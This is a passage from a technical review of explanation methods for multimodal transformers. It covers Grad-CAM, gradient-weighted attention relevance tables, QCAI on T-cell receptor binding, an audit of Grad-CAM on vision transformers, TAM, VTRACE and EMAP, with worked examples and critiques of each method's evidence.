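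Grad-CAM's maps agreed fairly well with occlusion maps, with a rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. They agreed much less with human attention maps, with a correlation of 0.136 on 1,374 pairs of questions and photographs. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the human maps for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by giving people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asking them to sharpen only what someone else would need to see to answer the question. The human maps are good, since a second group who saw only the partly sharpened photographs answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, against 80.0% with the originals.

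Selvaraju and colleagues call the network surprisingly good at finding the right regions, since random maps score 0. Grad-CAM compares less well with the other figures from Das and colleagues. Maps by different people correlated at 0.623 with each other. A fixed map that highlights the centre of every photograph, whatever the question, reached 0.458, more than three times Grad-CAM's figure. Networks with built-in attention reached about 0.25, and the best of these fell to 0.114 when Das and colleagues kept only the cases in which people had not favoured the centre. All these comparisons measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

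### What attention weights leave out

Transformers have since taken over much of this work. They split both inputs into tokens, and their attention layers pass information between the tokens. As in the breast cancer network MDL-IIA, every token has a query, a key and a value. With these in the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad O = AV$$

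where $d$ is the length of a query. Row $m$ of the attention matrix $A$ holds the shares that token $m$ draws from the others. The layer then adds the output $O$ to the tokens' previous content, which is called a residual connection. In cross-attention, the words might supply the queries and the image regions the keys and values. Each layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different learned weights.

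The tests below repeatedly use two transformers for visual question answering, VisualBERT and LXMERT. VisualBERT puts words and image regions into one list and uses only self-attention. LXMERT starts with separate branches for text and image, then adds cross-attention in both directions. Its image tokens are 36 regions proposed by an object detector, so its relevance maps colour whole boxes rather than individual pixels. Both networks compute the answer from an extra summary token at the start of the text.

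The attention matrix $A$ has a weight for every pair of tokens, but these weights alone are not a reliable explanation of the answer. A token with a high weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. After the first layer, each token's representation contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on the "hydrant" token may partly reflect the street behind it. Some heads matter more to the answer than others, which a simple average over heads ignores. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the answer's score.

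Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this last problem occurs. They removed the token with the largest score in each explanation and checked whether the network's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. On VQA 2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, raw attention failed in 40% of cases, meaning that the token with the most attention was evidence against the answer. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient cut the failure rate to 6%. Using only the gradient's size gave a failure rate of 25%, and using only its sign gave 27%, so both are useful.

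More common removal tests can miss this. For LXMERT, Liu and colleagues found that raw attention did about as well as gradient-weighted attention on some of these tests, despite having the wrong sign in roughly 40% of cases. The tests remove many tokens at a time, so one wrong token at the top of the list has little effect on the total.

### Four tables of relevance

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) tracks gradient-weighted attention through all the layers. The method keeps four tables that record how much each original token has contributed to each token at the current layer.

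| Table | Rows (current tokens) | Columns (original tokens) | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^{tt}$ | text | text | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
| $R^{ii}$ | image | image | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
| $R^{ti}$ | text | image | 0 |
| $R^{it}$ | image | text | 0 |

At the start, each token contains only itself, and no information has crossed between the inputs.

The program runs the network once and computes the gradient of the chosen answer's score $y$ with respect to every attention matrix. It then goes through the layers from first to last. For each layer, it condenses the heads into one matrix:

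$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

The plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the heads.

If the layer is self-attention among the text tokens, the updates are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}$$

The addition represents the residual connection, which keeps the old content. The product passes on what the tokens already contain. If the summary token draws 0.5 from "colour", and "colour" contains 0.2 of the hydrant, the summary token gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the hydrant.

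When text tokens draw from image tokens by cross-attention, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

The bars over $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ indicate a normalisation, which subtracts the starting 1s, rescales each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adds the 1s back. Gradients usually make the accumulated values small, so Chefer and colleagues normalise them to make a token's own content and the content it has absorbed count equally. The rules for image tokens are the same with $t$ and $i$ swapped.

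After the last layer, the summary token's row in $R^{tt}$ gives a score for each word in the question, and its row in $R^{ti}$ gives a score for each image region. The method therefore now produces a map for the question as well as the image. VisualBERT has a single list of tokens, so it needs only one table and the first self-attention rule.

### One update in numbers

Suppose that the text consists of the summary token and "colour", the image has a hydrant region and a pavement region, and the answer is "red". One self-attention layer has already run in each branch and left these tables, while $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ are still zero:

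$$R^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 0\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of $R^{ii}$ shows that the pavement token has absorbed 0.2 from the hydrant. Next comes a cross-attention layer with two heads, in which the text draws from the image. For the summary token, the values are:

| | Hydrant | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
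| Head 1: gradient | 1 | −3 |
| Head 1: product | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Head 2: attention | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 2: gradient | −0.5 | 1 |
| Head 2: product | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average after replacing negatives with zero | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last line is the first row of $\bar{A}$. Let the row for "colour" be 0 and 0.2.

Normalising comes next. Without its starting 1s, $R^{ii}$ has 0.2 and 0 in both rows. Rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, and adding the 1s back gives rows of (2, 0) and (1, 1). The same steps turn $R^{tt}$ into rows of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The update is then

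$$R^{ti} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6 & 0.4\\ 0.8 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

$R^{tt}$ stays as it was, because no text has reached the image tokens yet.

If the network ended here, the hydrant would score 1.6 and the pavement 0.4, a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio in the gradient-weighted attention was only 2 to 1. The method raises it partly because some of the information the pavement token passes on came from the hydrant.

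### Removing words and regions

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 randomly chosen questions from a visual question answering dataset. They removed the tokens of one input step by step, left the other input intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the most relevant tokens go first, a good map should give a small area. If the least relevant go first, it should give a large one. The gap between the two areas is a convenient summary, because a random order would give a gap of about 0. These are the results for LXMERT:

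| Method | Image: least relevant first | Image: most relevant first | Image: gap | Text: least relevant first | Text: most relevant first | Text: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 63.24 | 51.10 | 12.14 | 48.70 | 21.61 | 27.09 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 8.71 | 48.24 | 21.68 | 26.56 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 8.08 | 45.15 | 24.22 | 20.93 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 7.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 | 5.76 |
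| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 1.41 | 32.05 | 39.29 | −7.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 0.87 | 37.99 | 34.14 | 3.85 |

Transformer attribution, an earlier method by the same three researchers, weights the heads using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's relevance backwards through the network. Partial LRP does this only for the last attention layer. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers without using gradients, and Grad-CAM runs here on the last layer's attention maps.

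The new method does best on all four tests, but on text its lead over transformer attribution is tiny, which makes sense because both use the rule that dominates the text scores. The larger lead on images comes from the cross-attention rules. None of the baselines was designed for cross-attention, and Chefer and colleagues adapted them by using only the last cross-attention layer, so the comparison shows the benefit of following every layer rather than the merit of these particular rules. Rollout did worse than random on text, since removing the words it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest.

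For every method that works at all, removing image regions affects accuracy less than removing words. This is partly because a network can often guess the answer from the question. Chefer and colleagues note that accuracy stays above zero even when a whole input is removed. For VisualBERT, they plot the curves but don't report the areas under them. Their method performed about as well as transformer attribution on this model, and clearly better on one of the text tests.

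### Which steps are derived and which are heuristic

If a transformer's attention layers only mixed tokens in fixed proportions and added the result to the old content, some of the rules would follow from arithmetic: the starting values, the additions, and the products that pass on earlier mixtures. The cross-attention update would be $R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + AR^{ii}$. In the example, using this update with $\bar{A}$ in place of $A$ gives the hydrant 0.52 and the pavement 0.20, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The normalisation and the extra factor $(\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}$, neither of which follows from the mixing, raise the ratio to 4 to 1.

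Real layers also transform the values and send each token through fully connected layers. The tables don't track either step, although the gradients reflect them indirectly.

The use of gradients is also a heuristic. Every $\bar{A}$ contains the gradient of the final score, so a product of two of them contains it twice. In VisualBERT, where no normalisation is applied, multiplying all the answer scores by 10 would make contributions through one layer 10 times larger and contributions through two layers 100 times larger. The highest-scoring answer would stay the same, but the map could change. An attribution derived by the chain rule would grow uniformly by a factor of 10.

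Chefer and colleagues tested some of these choices by leaving them out. Without the running totals, the maps were useless, with gaps of about 0 for both images and text. The more debatable steps hardly mattered for LXMERT. Skipping the normalisation reduced the image gap from 12.1 to 11.9, and adding only $\bar{A}$ in the cross-attention update reduced it to 11.6. Both simplified versions were slightly better when the most relevant regions were removed first. The steps helped more in DETR, a transformer that detects objects in photographs. When the researchers used the maps to outline the detected objects, average precision was 13.1 with the full method, 11.7 without normalisation and 11.5 with the simpler update, compared with 7.2 for the best other method.

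Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, object to another assumption, that old and new content count equally in every addition. They weight the two parts by gradient times activation instead. Their weighting beat the original rules in tests that removed words, but for images they claim an advantage only over rollout.

### Evidence against an answer

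The pavement in the worked example has products of −0.6 and 0.4, which average −0.1. Overall, then, the summary token's attention to the pavement lowers the score for "red". But the method replaces −0.6 with zero before averaging, so the pavement gets 0.2 instead. A map can therefore colour a region that counts against the answer. A region with only negative products in every head would get zero from this step, just like a region the network doesn't use.

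Chefer and colleagues remove negative contributions, following their earlier method. Their gradient-weighted maps are still much better than raw attention, but the negative contributions are needed to explain why the network gave "red" and "yellow" similar scores. For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues recover them by reversing the sign of the gradients, which maps the regions whose removal would make the network more confident. Reversing the sign would also work for attention.

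The two crossing tables could also mislead a reader who is looking for interactions, because they record how information travelled between the inputs, not whether the effect of a region depended on a word. $R^{ti}$ looks like a second-order attribution because each cell pairs a text token with an image region, but its cells can be positive even when the model is additive. This happens, for example, if the summary token draws fixed shares from the image regions, whatever the question, and the answer's score adds the text content to the image content.

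Huang and colleagues try to capture interactions better by tracing each layer's attention back to the original words and regions, then multiplying the results for the two directions. They describe the one map they show as very homogeneous. They tested their scores for words and regions by removing those inputs, but they did not test their scores for pairs.

### Checking attention maps against protein structures

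For most photographs, nobody knows which regions a network should use, but a similar problem in biology has a physical reference. In *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding*, Li, Yin, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain networks that predict whether a T cell, a kind of immune cell, recognises a peptide. Peptides are short protein fragments that MHC molecules present to T cells. Two loops of the T cell's receptor, CDR3a and CDR3b, bind to the peptide. The study's main network, TULIP, receives the sequences of both loops and the peptide, with one token per amino acid. It processes each sequence in a separate branch, then uses cross-attention to pass information from the loop tokens to the peptide tokens.

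The method, QCAI, starts with the same gradient-weighted attention as Chefer and colleagues' method. It then turns this table of pairs into one score per amino acid. For the loops, which supply the keys, it takes the largest value in each column. For the peptide, it tries to undo the multiplication of queries and keys by multiplying the table with a pseudoinverse of the key matrix (a substitute for the inverse, which non-square matrices lack), then takes the largest value for each token. It compares each result with the gradient times the key or query itself and keeps the larger number. When several cross-attention layers contribute, it keeps the largest score among them.

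The pseudoinverse step is a heuristic, even though the paper presents it as algebra. It leaves out the softmax and treats a cell-by-cell product as a matrix product, and the matrix dimensions match only if both sequences have the same length. The formulas also use the gradient of a loss, and a loss goes down as the prediction improves, so keeping the positive products would select attention that makes the prediction worse unless the program reverses the sign.

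To test the scores, Li and colleagues collected 274 measured structures of receptors bound to peptides. For each amino acid in a loop, they computed the distance to the nearest peptide atom, and for each amino acid in the peptide, the distance to the nearest loop atom. They counted amino acids within a threshold of 3 to 6 ångströms as contacts (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They also removed the highest-scoring amino acids, four from a loop or seven from the peptide, and measured the change in the log-odds of the prediction. A more negative change means a greater effect.

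| | CDR3a | CDR3b | Peptide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve for contacts, QCAI | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| Change in log-odds, QCAI | −3.33 | −3.50 | −1.47 |
| Change in log-odds, best other method | −2.94 | −3.25 | −1.17 |
| Hit rate at the 25% setting, QCAI | 79.1% | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| Hit rate at the 25% setting, best other method | 68.5% | 72.6% | 72.2% |

QCAI beat all seven other methods on these measures, but the areas are barely above chance. An area of 0.549 means a random contact outranks a random non-contact about 55% of the time.

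The hit rates look much more impressive than those areas and are hard to reconcile with them. Li and colleagues define a hit rate as the share of the top-scoring fraction of amino acids that is also in the closest fraction. Random selection should then score 25% when choosing a quarter of the amino acids and 50% when choosing half. QCAI's rates fall from 74–79% at the 25% setting to 55–57% at the 50% setting. This pattern would make sense if "25%" meant keeping everything above the 25th percentile. Random selection would then score about 75%, and the peptide result of 74.3% would be no better than chance. The paper gives no random baseline to test this interpretation.

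The removal results are better evidence that QCAI finds what TULIP uses, though they are not all consistent. On a second measure, the average drop in the network's confidence, QCAI scored best for CDR3b and the peptide but worst of all eight methods for CDR3a. The comparison was also limited, because it applied methods that combine attention matrices across layers only to TULIP's self-attention and left out the rules of Chefer and colleagues. Chefer and colleagues had tested their rules on DETR, which has a separate encoder and decoder, although Li and colleagues say that existing methods can't handle such networks.

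### Is physical contact the right reference?

Li and colleagues argue that proteins must pack closely to form a stable bond, which makes distance a simple but useful measure of importance. Its advantage over a doctor's outline or a volunteer's sharpened photograph is that it is measured and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But distance measures what matters for how two molecules bind, and TULIP never receives their structures. It learns from sequences and may rely on any pattern that happens to accompany binding in its training data. If it relies on amino acids that touch nothing, a map that faithfully shows this would score badly.

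Two structures in the study, whose receptors differ by only two amino acids in CDR3b, show the difficulty. QCAI gives high scores to part of this loop in one receptor and low scores to the corresponding part in the other, although both parts touch the peptide. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that small sequence changes can affect the quality of the explanation. It is just as possible that the explanation is right and TULIP used the two loops differently.

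A good score can also mislead. If contacts tend to lie near the middle of a loop, a map that always highlights the middle would highlight many of them without using any information from the network. The map with a bright centre similarly matched human attention better than Grad-CAM did. Comparing QCAI with a map based only on position would show how much of its small advantage over chance remains after accounting for position. Contact is a reasonable check of a map's biological plausibility, but not of its faithfulness to the network.

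*TCR-EML*, a follow-up by the same group, argues that explanations added after training don't explicitly model biochemical mechanisms such as known binding regions. It proposes building explainable layers into the network instead.

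## Grad-CAM on transformers: an audit of 175 papers

Many researchers explain transformers with Grad-CAM instead of tracing relevance through all the layers. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for the feature maps of convolutional networks. A transformer has no such maps, so researchers have to choose what to use instead. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found that most don't explain this choice.

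### Folding tokens into a grid

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The standard design adds a class token, which gathers information from the patches and is the only token the classifier uses. In ViT-B/16, a common model, each of the 197 tokens consists of 768 numbers, so a layer's output is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns, without separate axes for image height and width.

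To apply Grad-CAM, a program removes the class token's row and arranges the other 196 rows in a 14 by 14 grid, with the first 14 patches in the top line, the next 14 in the second, and so on. Each of the 768 columns then forms its own grid, which can serve as a feature map in the ordinary Grad-CAM formula.

The folding itself is harmless, because the patches keep their order. The trouble is that a transformer has many tables to fold.

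### More than 100 maps for one photograph

A transformer layer first normalises its tokens. Attention then mixes them, and the layer adds the result to the original tokens. After a second normalisation, a small fully connected network processes each token separately, and the layer adds its output too. Wall and colleagues list six places along this path where researchers can take the values for a saliency map.

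| Values used | Size in ViT-B/16 | What the map is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalisation | 197 × 768 | Each patch's token before this layer mixes it with others |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | How much the class token draws from each patch |
| Outputs of the attention heads | 197 × 64 per head | What each patch's token has just collected from all tokens |
| Tokens after the second normalisation | 197 × 768 | Each patch's token after the mixing |
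| Output of the fully connected network | 197 × 768 | What this network adds to each patch's token |
| Output of the whole layer | 197 × 768 | Everything each patch's token now contains |

Grad-CAM weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or the class token. With six sources, two kinds of weights and 12 layers, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps, plus 12 that show raw attention.

Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. These differences show that "we used Grad-CAM" doesn't specify which map was computed, and that authors could pick the most convincing one, even without meaning to. One photograph can't show which recipe is best, and Wall and colleagues don't claim it does.

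Some maps from the last layer are nearly blank because the patch tokens can't pass anything to the class token after the last round of attention. Changing them doesn't change the score, so their gradients are zero, and so are the weights. Tokens taken after the first normalisation don't have this problem because they still go through one round of attention. Using the class token's gradients also avoids the zeros, but it assumes that a feature means the same thing in a patch token as in the class token.

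Another problem is that tokens in deep layers no longer describe only their own patches. Tokens taken after the first normalisation already reflect relations between patches in every layer except the first, although Wall and colleagues write that they don't yet do so. By the twelfth layer, they have been through 11 rounds of attention. If a token kept 80% of its content in each round and took 20% from the rest of the image, only about 9% of its content would come from its own patch after 11 rounds ($0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$), yet the heatmap would place its whole score on that patch. Convolutional networks mix information too, but only between neighbours, so a deep cell still describes the area around its position. Attention can bring in information from the opposite corner of the image in one step. Real tokens don't mix at a fixed rate, but in the terrier example the middle layers often gave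 more plausible maps than the last one.

### Matching a photograph with a text

Cross-attention between text tokens and image patches leaves fewer places to compute a spatial map with Grad-CAM. If a text has 10 tokens and an image has 196 patches, each head's attention weights form a 10 by 196 table, and each row can be reshaped into a 14 by 14 map for one text token. The image tokens entering the layer also keep their spatial positions. Everything the layer computes after the attention weights has 10 rows, one per text token, so it can't be reshaped into an image map.

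Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, use the attention weights to answer questions about photographs with three ready-made networks. BLIP, an image-text model, scores how well the photograph matches the question, and a variant of Grad-CAM finds the patches that matter to this score. A captioning network then describes samples of these patches. Finally, a language model answers the question from the captions alone, without access to the photograph. The relevance of patch $i$ is

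$$\text{rel}(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0, \frac{\partial\,\text{sim}}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ji}}\Big)A^{(h)}_{ji}$$

where $A^{(h)}_{ji}$ is the attention that word $j$ pays to patch $i$ in head $h$, $M$ and $H$ are the numbers of text tokens and heads, and $\text{sim}$ is the matching score. Like the relevance rules of Chefer and colleagues, this formula multiplies each attention weight by its own slope and drops negative products. Ordinary Grad-CAM would average the slopes over all patches first.

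The resulting map shows which patches of the photograph make it match the question. It can't explain the answer, because BLIP computes the score before a different network produces the answer.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents two kinds of map for ALBEF, a model with an image encoder, a text encoder and a third encoder that fuses their outputs by cross-attention. One kind uses the class token's attention to the patches in the image encoder's last layer, and the gradients of a similarity score between a summary of the image and a summary of the text. The image encoder never receives the text, so its attention weights are the same for "the dog" and "the bed", and only the gradients differ. This map shows which patches bring the image summary closer to the text summary.

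The other kind of map comes from after the fusion. It combines the words' attention to the image patches in the third cross-attention layer with the gradients of an image-text matching score. Here the text influences the attention weights themselves, and the map shows which patches the words attended to in a way that supported a match.

To compare the two, Li and colleagues used RefCOCO+, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. They used the maps to choose among boxes proposed by a detector. On the two test sets, the maps from the image encoder led to the right box for 60.1% and 40.2% of phrases, and the maps from after the fusion did so for 65.9% and 46.3%. The comparison changes the layer, the score and the kind of attention together, so fusion may not explain the whole improvement. The third layer was also the best of the cross-attention layers at locating objects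 in the validation set, which is a measure of plausibility.

Maps from the third layer also correlated at 0.205 with the human attention maps of Das and colleagues. Li and colleagues call this high. The correlation is higher than in the original Grad-CAM study, but less than half that of a fixed map with a bright centre.

These maps average over all words in the text, which hides differences between words. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", Wall and colleagues made separate maps for each word and each cross-attention layer of BLIP. The maps varied by word and by layer, and many became diffuse or vanished in later layers.

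### What the papers leave out

Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 and limited the results to papers published since 2021 in three freely accessible sources: a computer vision archive, the NeurIPS conference and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of the roughly 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a transformer. They sorted these 175 papers by what each cited for its method.

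| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A version for transformers, or the authors' own justification | 26 | 15% |
| A work with such a version, but no statement that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Citations are an imperfect measure of what a paper reports, because a paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM may still name the layer it used. The audit doesn't count how many do. It does examine 13 distinct methods more closely, and even their descriptions have gaps. Five don't specify exactly which values the map uses, five are unclear about how the method averages over heads or tokens, and three are unclear about what happens to the class token.

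One of the 13 is a lung nodule classifier by Xue and colleagues. They give each patch token a single weight, multiply the token's features by it and add up the results over all patches. As Wall and colleagues reproduce the formula, this sum has one number per feature rather than one per patch. It therefore can't produce a heatmap, so the program must have computed something else.

The audit recommends that authors state the layer, the values used and the score whose gradient they compute, including whether they take that score before or after the softmax. They should also explain how they treat tokens that aren't patches, how they average over heads, tokens and layers, and how they turn the result back into an image. For models with text, they should say which words the map covers, and all of these details would fit in a short paragraph.

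Later papers can misreport a layer choice even when the original paper states it. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong et al.) reports using the eighth cross-attention layer. *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (2023) reports using layer 6, "following Tiong et al.", and the audit describes the layer in *Plug-and-Play VQA* as unspecified.

### Can a poorly described map still be useful?

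Wall and colleagues assessed how well papers describe their maps, not whether the maps are faithful. They acknowledge that a fully described map can be a poor explanation. An undocumented method may also happen to produce a good one. Of the 175 papers, 135 use their maps only as illustrations, and a vague description of those maps does little harm if no claim depends on them.

This defence needs evidence that the maps work, and one convincing map isn't enough when authors can choose from more than 100. A fair test would fix the recipe in advance and compare its maps with a random choice of patches on new images. Tiong and colleagues come fairly close to this test, and the maps did help their system answer VQA 2.0 questions. It answered 62.1% correctly when Grad-CAM guided the choice of patches, compared with 58.4% with random patches and 58.6% when the captions described the whole image.

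But in the same study, the choice of cross-attention layer changed accuracy by up to 3 percentage points, almost as much as the 3.7 points gained by using the maps instead of random patches. This comparison is rough because the layer test sampled 50 patches per caption instead of 20. Someone who knows only that the system uses "Grad-CAM" could pick a worse layer and lose most of the benefit. In the audit, 23 papers use maps this way, as a component of a larger system, and a missing detail can change their results as well as their pictures.

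### Models that answer in sentences

Multimodal language models such as Qwen2-VL generate their answers one token at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the earlier tokens, so an answer of 30 tokens needs 30 maps. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these maps interfere with each other. For example, when Qwen2-VL generates "plate" and then "fork", the ordinary map for "fork" also highlights the plate.

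Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), starts from the model's output layer, which has a list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Normally, the model multiplies these weights by its latest token to score what comes next. TAM multiplies the weights for "fork" by each image token instead, which gives a map $A$. It makes similar maps for the words of the question and for the answer so far, and averages them into a map $E$, in which words closely related to "fork" count more. The final map is

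$$\bar{A} = \text{ReLU}\big(D(A - sE)\big), \qquad s = \frac{\sum_i A_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^2}$$

where $D$ is a filter that removes isolated specks, and this value of $s$ makes the difference between $A$ and $sE$ as small as possible.

For example, suppose the map for "fork" is 3 on the plate, 4 on the fork and 0 on the tablecloth, and the map for "plate", the only earlier word that matters, is 4, 2 and 0 on the same regions. Then $s$ = (12 + 8)/(16 + 4) = 1, and the subtraction leaves −1, 2 and 0. Ignoring the filter, only the fork has a positive value.

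The map looks better, but it may be less faithful. If the model wrote "fork" partly because forks often lie next to plates, the plate was a real reason, and TAM has removed it. A more basic problem is that in models like Qwen2-VL, the map $A$ for "fork" normally doesn't depend on the question. A token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, and the image normally comes before the question, so the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. In the last layer, the image tokens also no longer affect the answer, just as the last patch tokens don't affect a classifier. TAM therefore shows which patches the output layer associates with "fork", and these aren't necessarily the patches that led the model to write the word.

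Li and colleagues tested TAM on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection. For object words, they measured the overlap between the map and a hand-drawn outline of the object. For function words such as "the" and "is", they measured how much of the image the map left blank. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, and all values are percentages.

| | Object words | Function words | Combined |
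|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| With the subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| With the filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| With both (TAM) | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

On its own, the subtraction mostly blanks the maps for function words. The filter helps more than the subtraction with object words, but it only cleans up the maps visually and uses no information about how the model works. It's also debatable whether function words should have blank maps, since a model choosing between "is" and "are" may well need visual information about how many objects there are.

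These scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues decided against removal tests because the model generates different text when the image changes, which makes the results hard to compare. Other researchers avoid this problem by keeping the original answer fixed, removing parts of the image and measuring the probability the model still assigns to the same words. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) does this for single words, and *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does it for whole answers. A weakness of this test is that the model can predict some words from the preceding text alone, such as "fork" after "a knife and a".

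Yuan and colleagues introduce VTRACE, which follows the influence of each image patch through all the words the model writes before its answer. In one example, the patch with an officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct influence alone, but second when all indirect paths are included. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, they removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the likelihood curve, where lower is better. VTRACE scored 0.352, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.384. When they restored patches to a blank image, where higher is better, VTRACE scored 0.600 and the best other method scored 0.563.

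VTRACE also ranks words and patches on a common scale. To find out how much each input matters as a whole, Yuan and colleagues hide the image, the text and then both, and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls each time. Call these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's Shapley value is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the text's is the same with $I$ and $T$ swapped. The same three drops also reveal the interaction, $D_I + D_T - D_{IT}$, but VTRACE doesn't use this number. Its ranking therefore can't show whether the model combined the image with the text or merely added up their separate evidence.

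## Posts with text and images: does the classifier combine them?

A photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Lovely sunshine" is sarcastic, although neither the photograph nor the caption is sarcastic by itself. People who build classifiers for social media posts usually hope that their models pick up such combinations. They usually argue that if a transformer with cross-attention beats a simple additive model, the interactions must have helped. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, doubt this argument because the gaps are often small, and a lucky random seed or a more thorough search for good settings can produce them. Their alternative needs only one trained model, which they replace with the additive model closest to it to measure how much accuracy drops.

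### Every text with every image

They call the method EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive projection. It takes $N$ posts, usually from the test set, and runs the classifier on every text with every image. This gives an $N$ by $N$ table of scores for each class, taken before the softmax. Only the $N$ cells on the diagonal are real posts. EMAP averages each text's scores over all images and each image's scores over all texts. For each post, it then adds the two averages and subtracts the mean of the whole table:

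$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

Here $f(t_i, v_j)$ is the score for text $i$ with image $j$. Both averages include the overall level of the scores, which would count twice without the subtraction. (One equation in the paper prints a plus sign here, but the algorithm uses a minus.)

For example, take two texts and two photographs, and a classifier that scores how cheerful a post is:

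| | Sunny beach | Flooded street | Average for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely sunshine" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Pouring with rain" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average for the image | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For "Lovely sunshine" with the beach, EMAP gives 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3, which is the original score. It also reproduces the other three scores, because this classifier only adds the effects of the text and the image. The rainy text lowers the score by 1 with either photograph, and the flood lowers it by 2 with either text.

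Another classifier scores whether the text describes the photograph:

| | Sunny beach | Flooded street | Average for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely sunshine" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Pouring with rain" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is 0, so EMAP gives 0 in all four cells. Nothing remains of this classifier's ability, because all of it was interaction.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes as close to the full table, measured by the squared differences over all $N^2$ cells. The proof uses the fact that the best fit's errors must average zero in every row and every column, as EMAP's do. If the errors in one row averaged 0.2, for example, raising that text's term by 0.2 would reduce the total squared error.

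EMAP removes the same kind of interaction as in the running example $p + q + pq$, but measures it using other posts instead of blank inputs. This interaction is the post's score, minus the score of its text with another image, minus the score of its image with another text, plus the score of that other text with that other image, averaged over all choices of the other text and image. This avoids grey squares and black scans, since every text and image is real and only the pairings are artificial.

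### Does EMAP do damage where it should?

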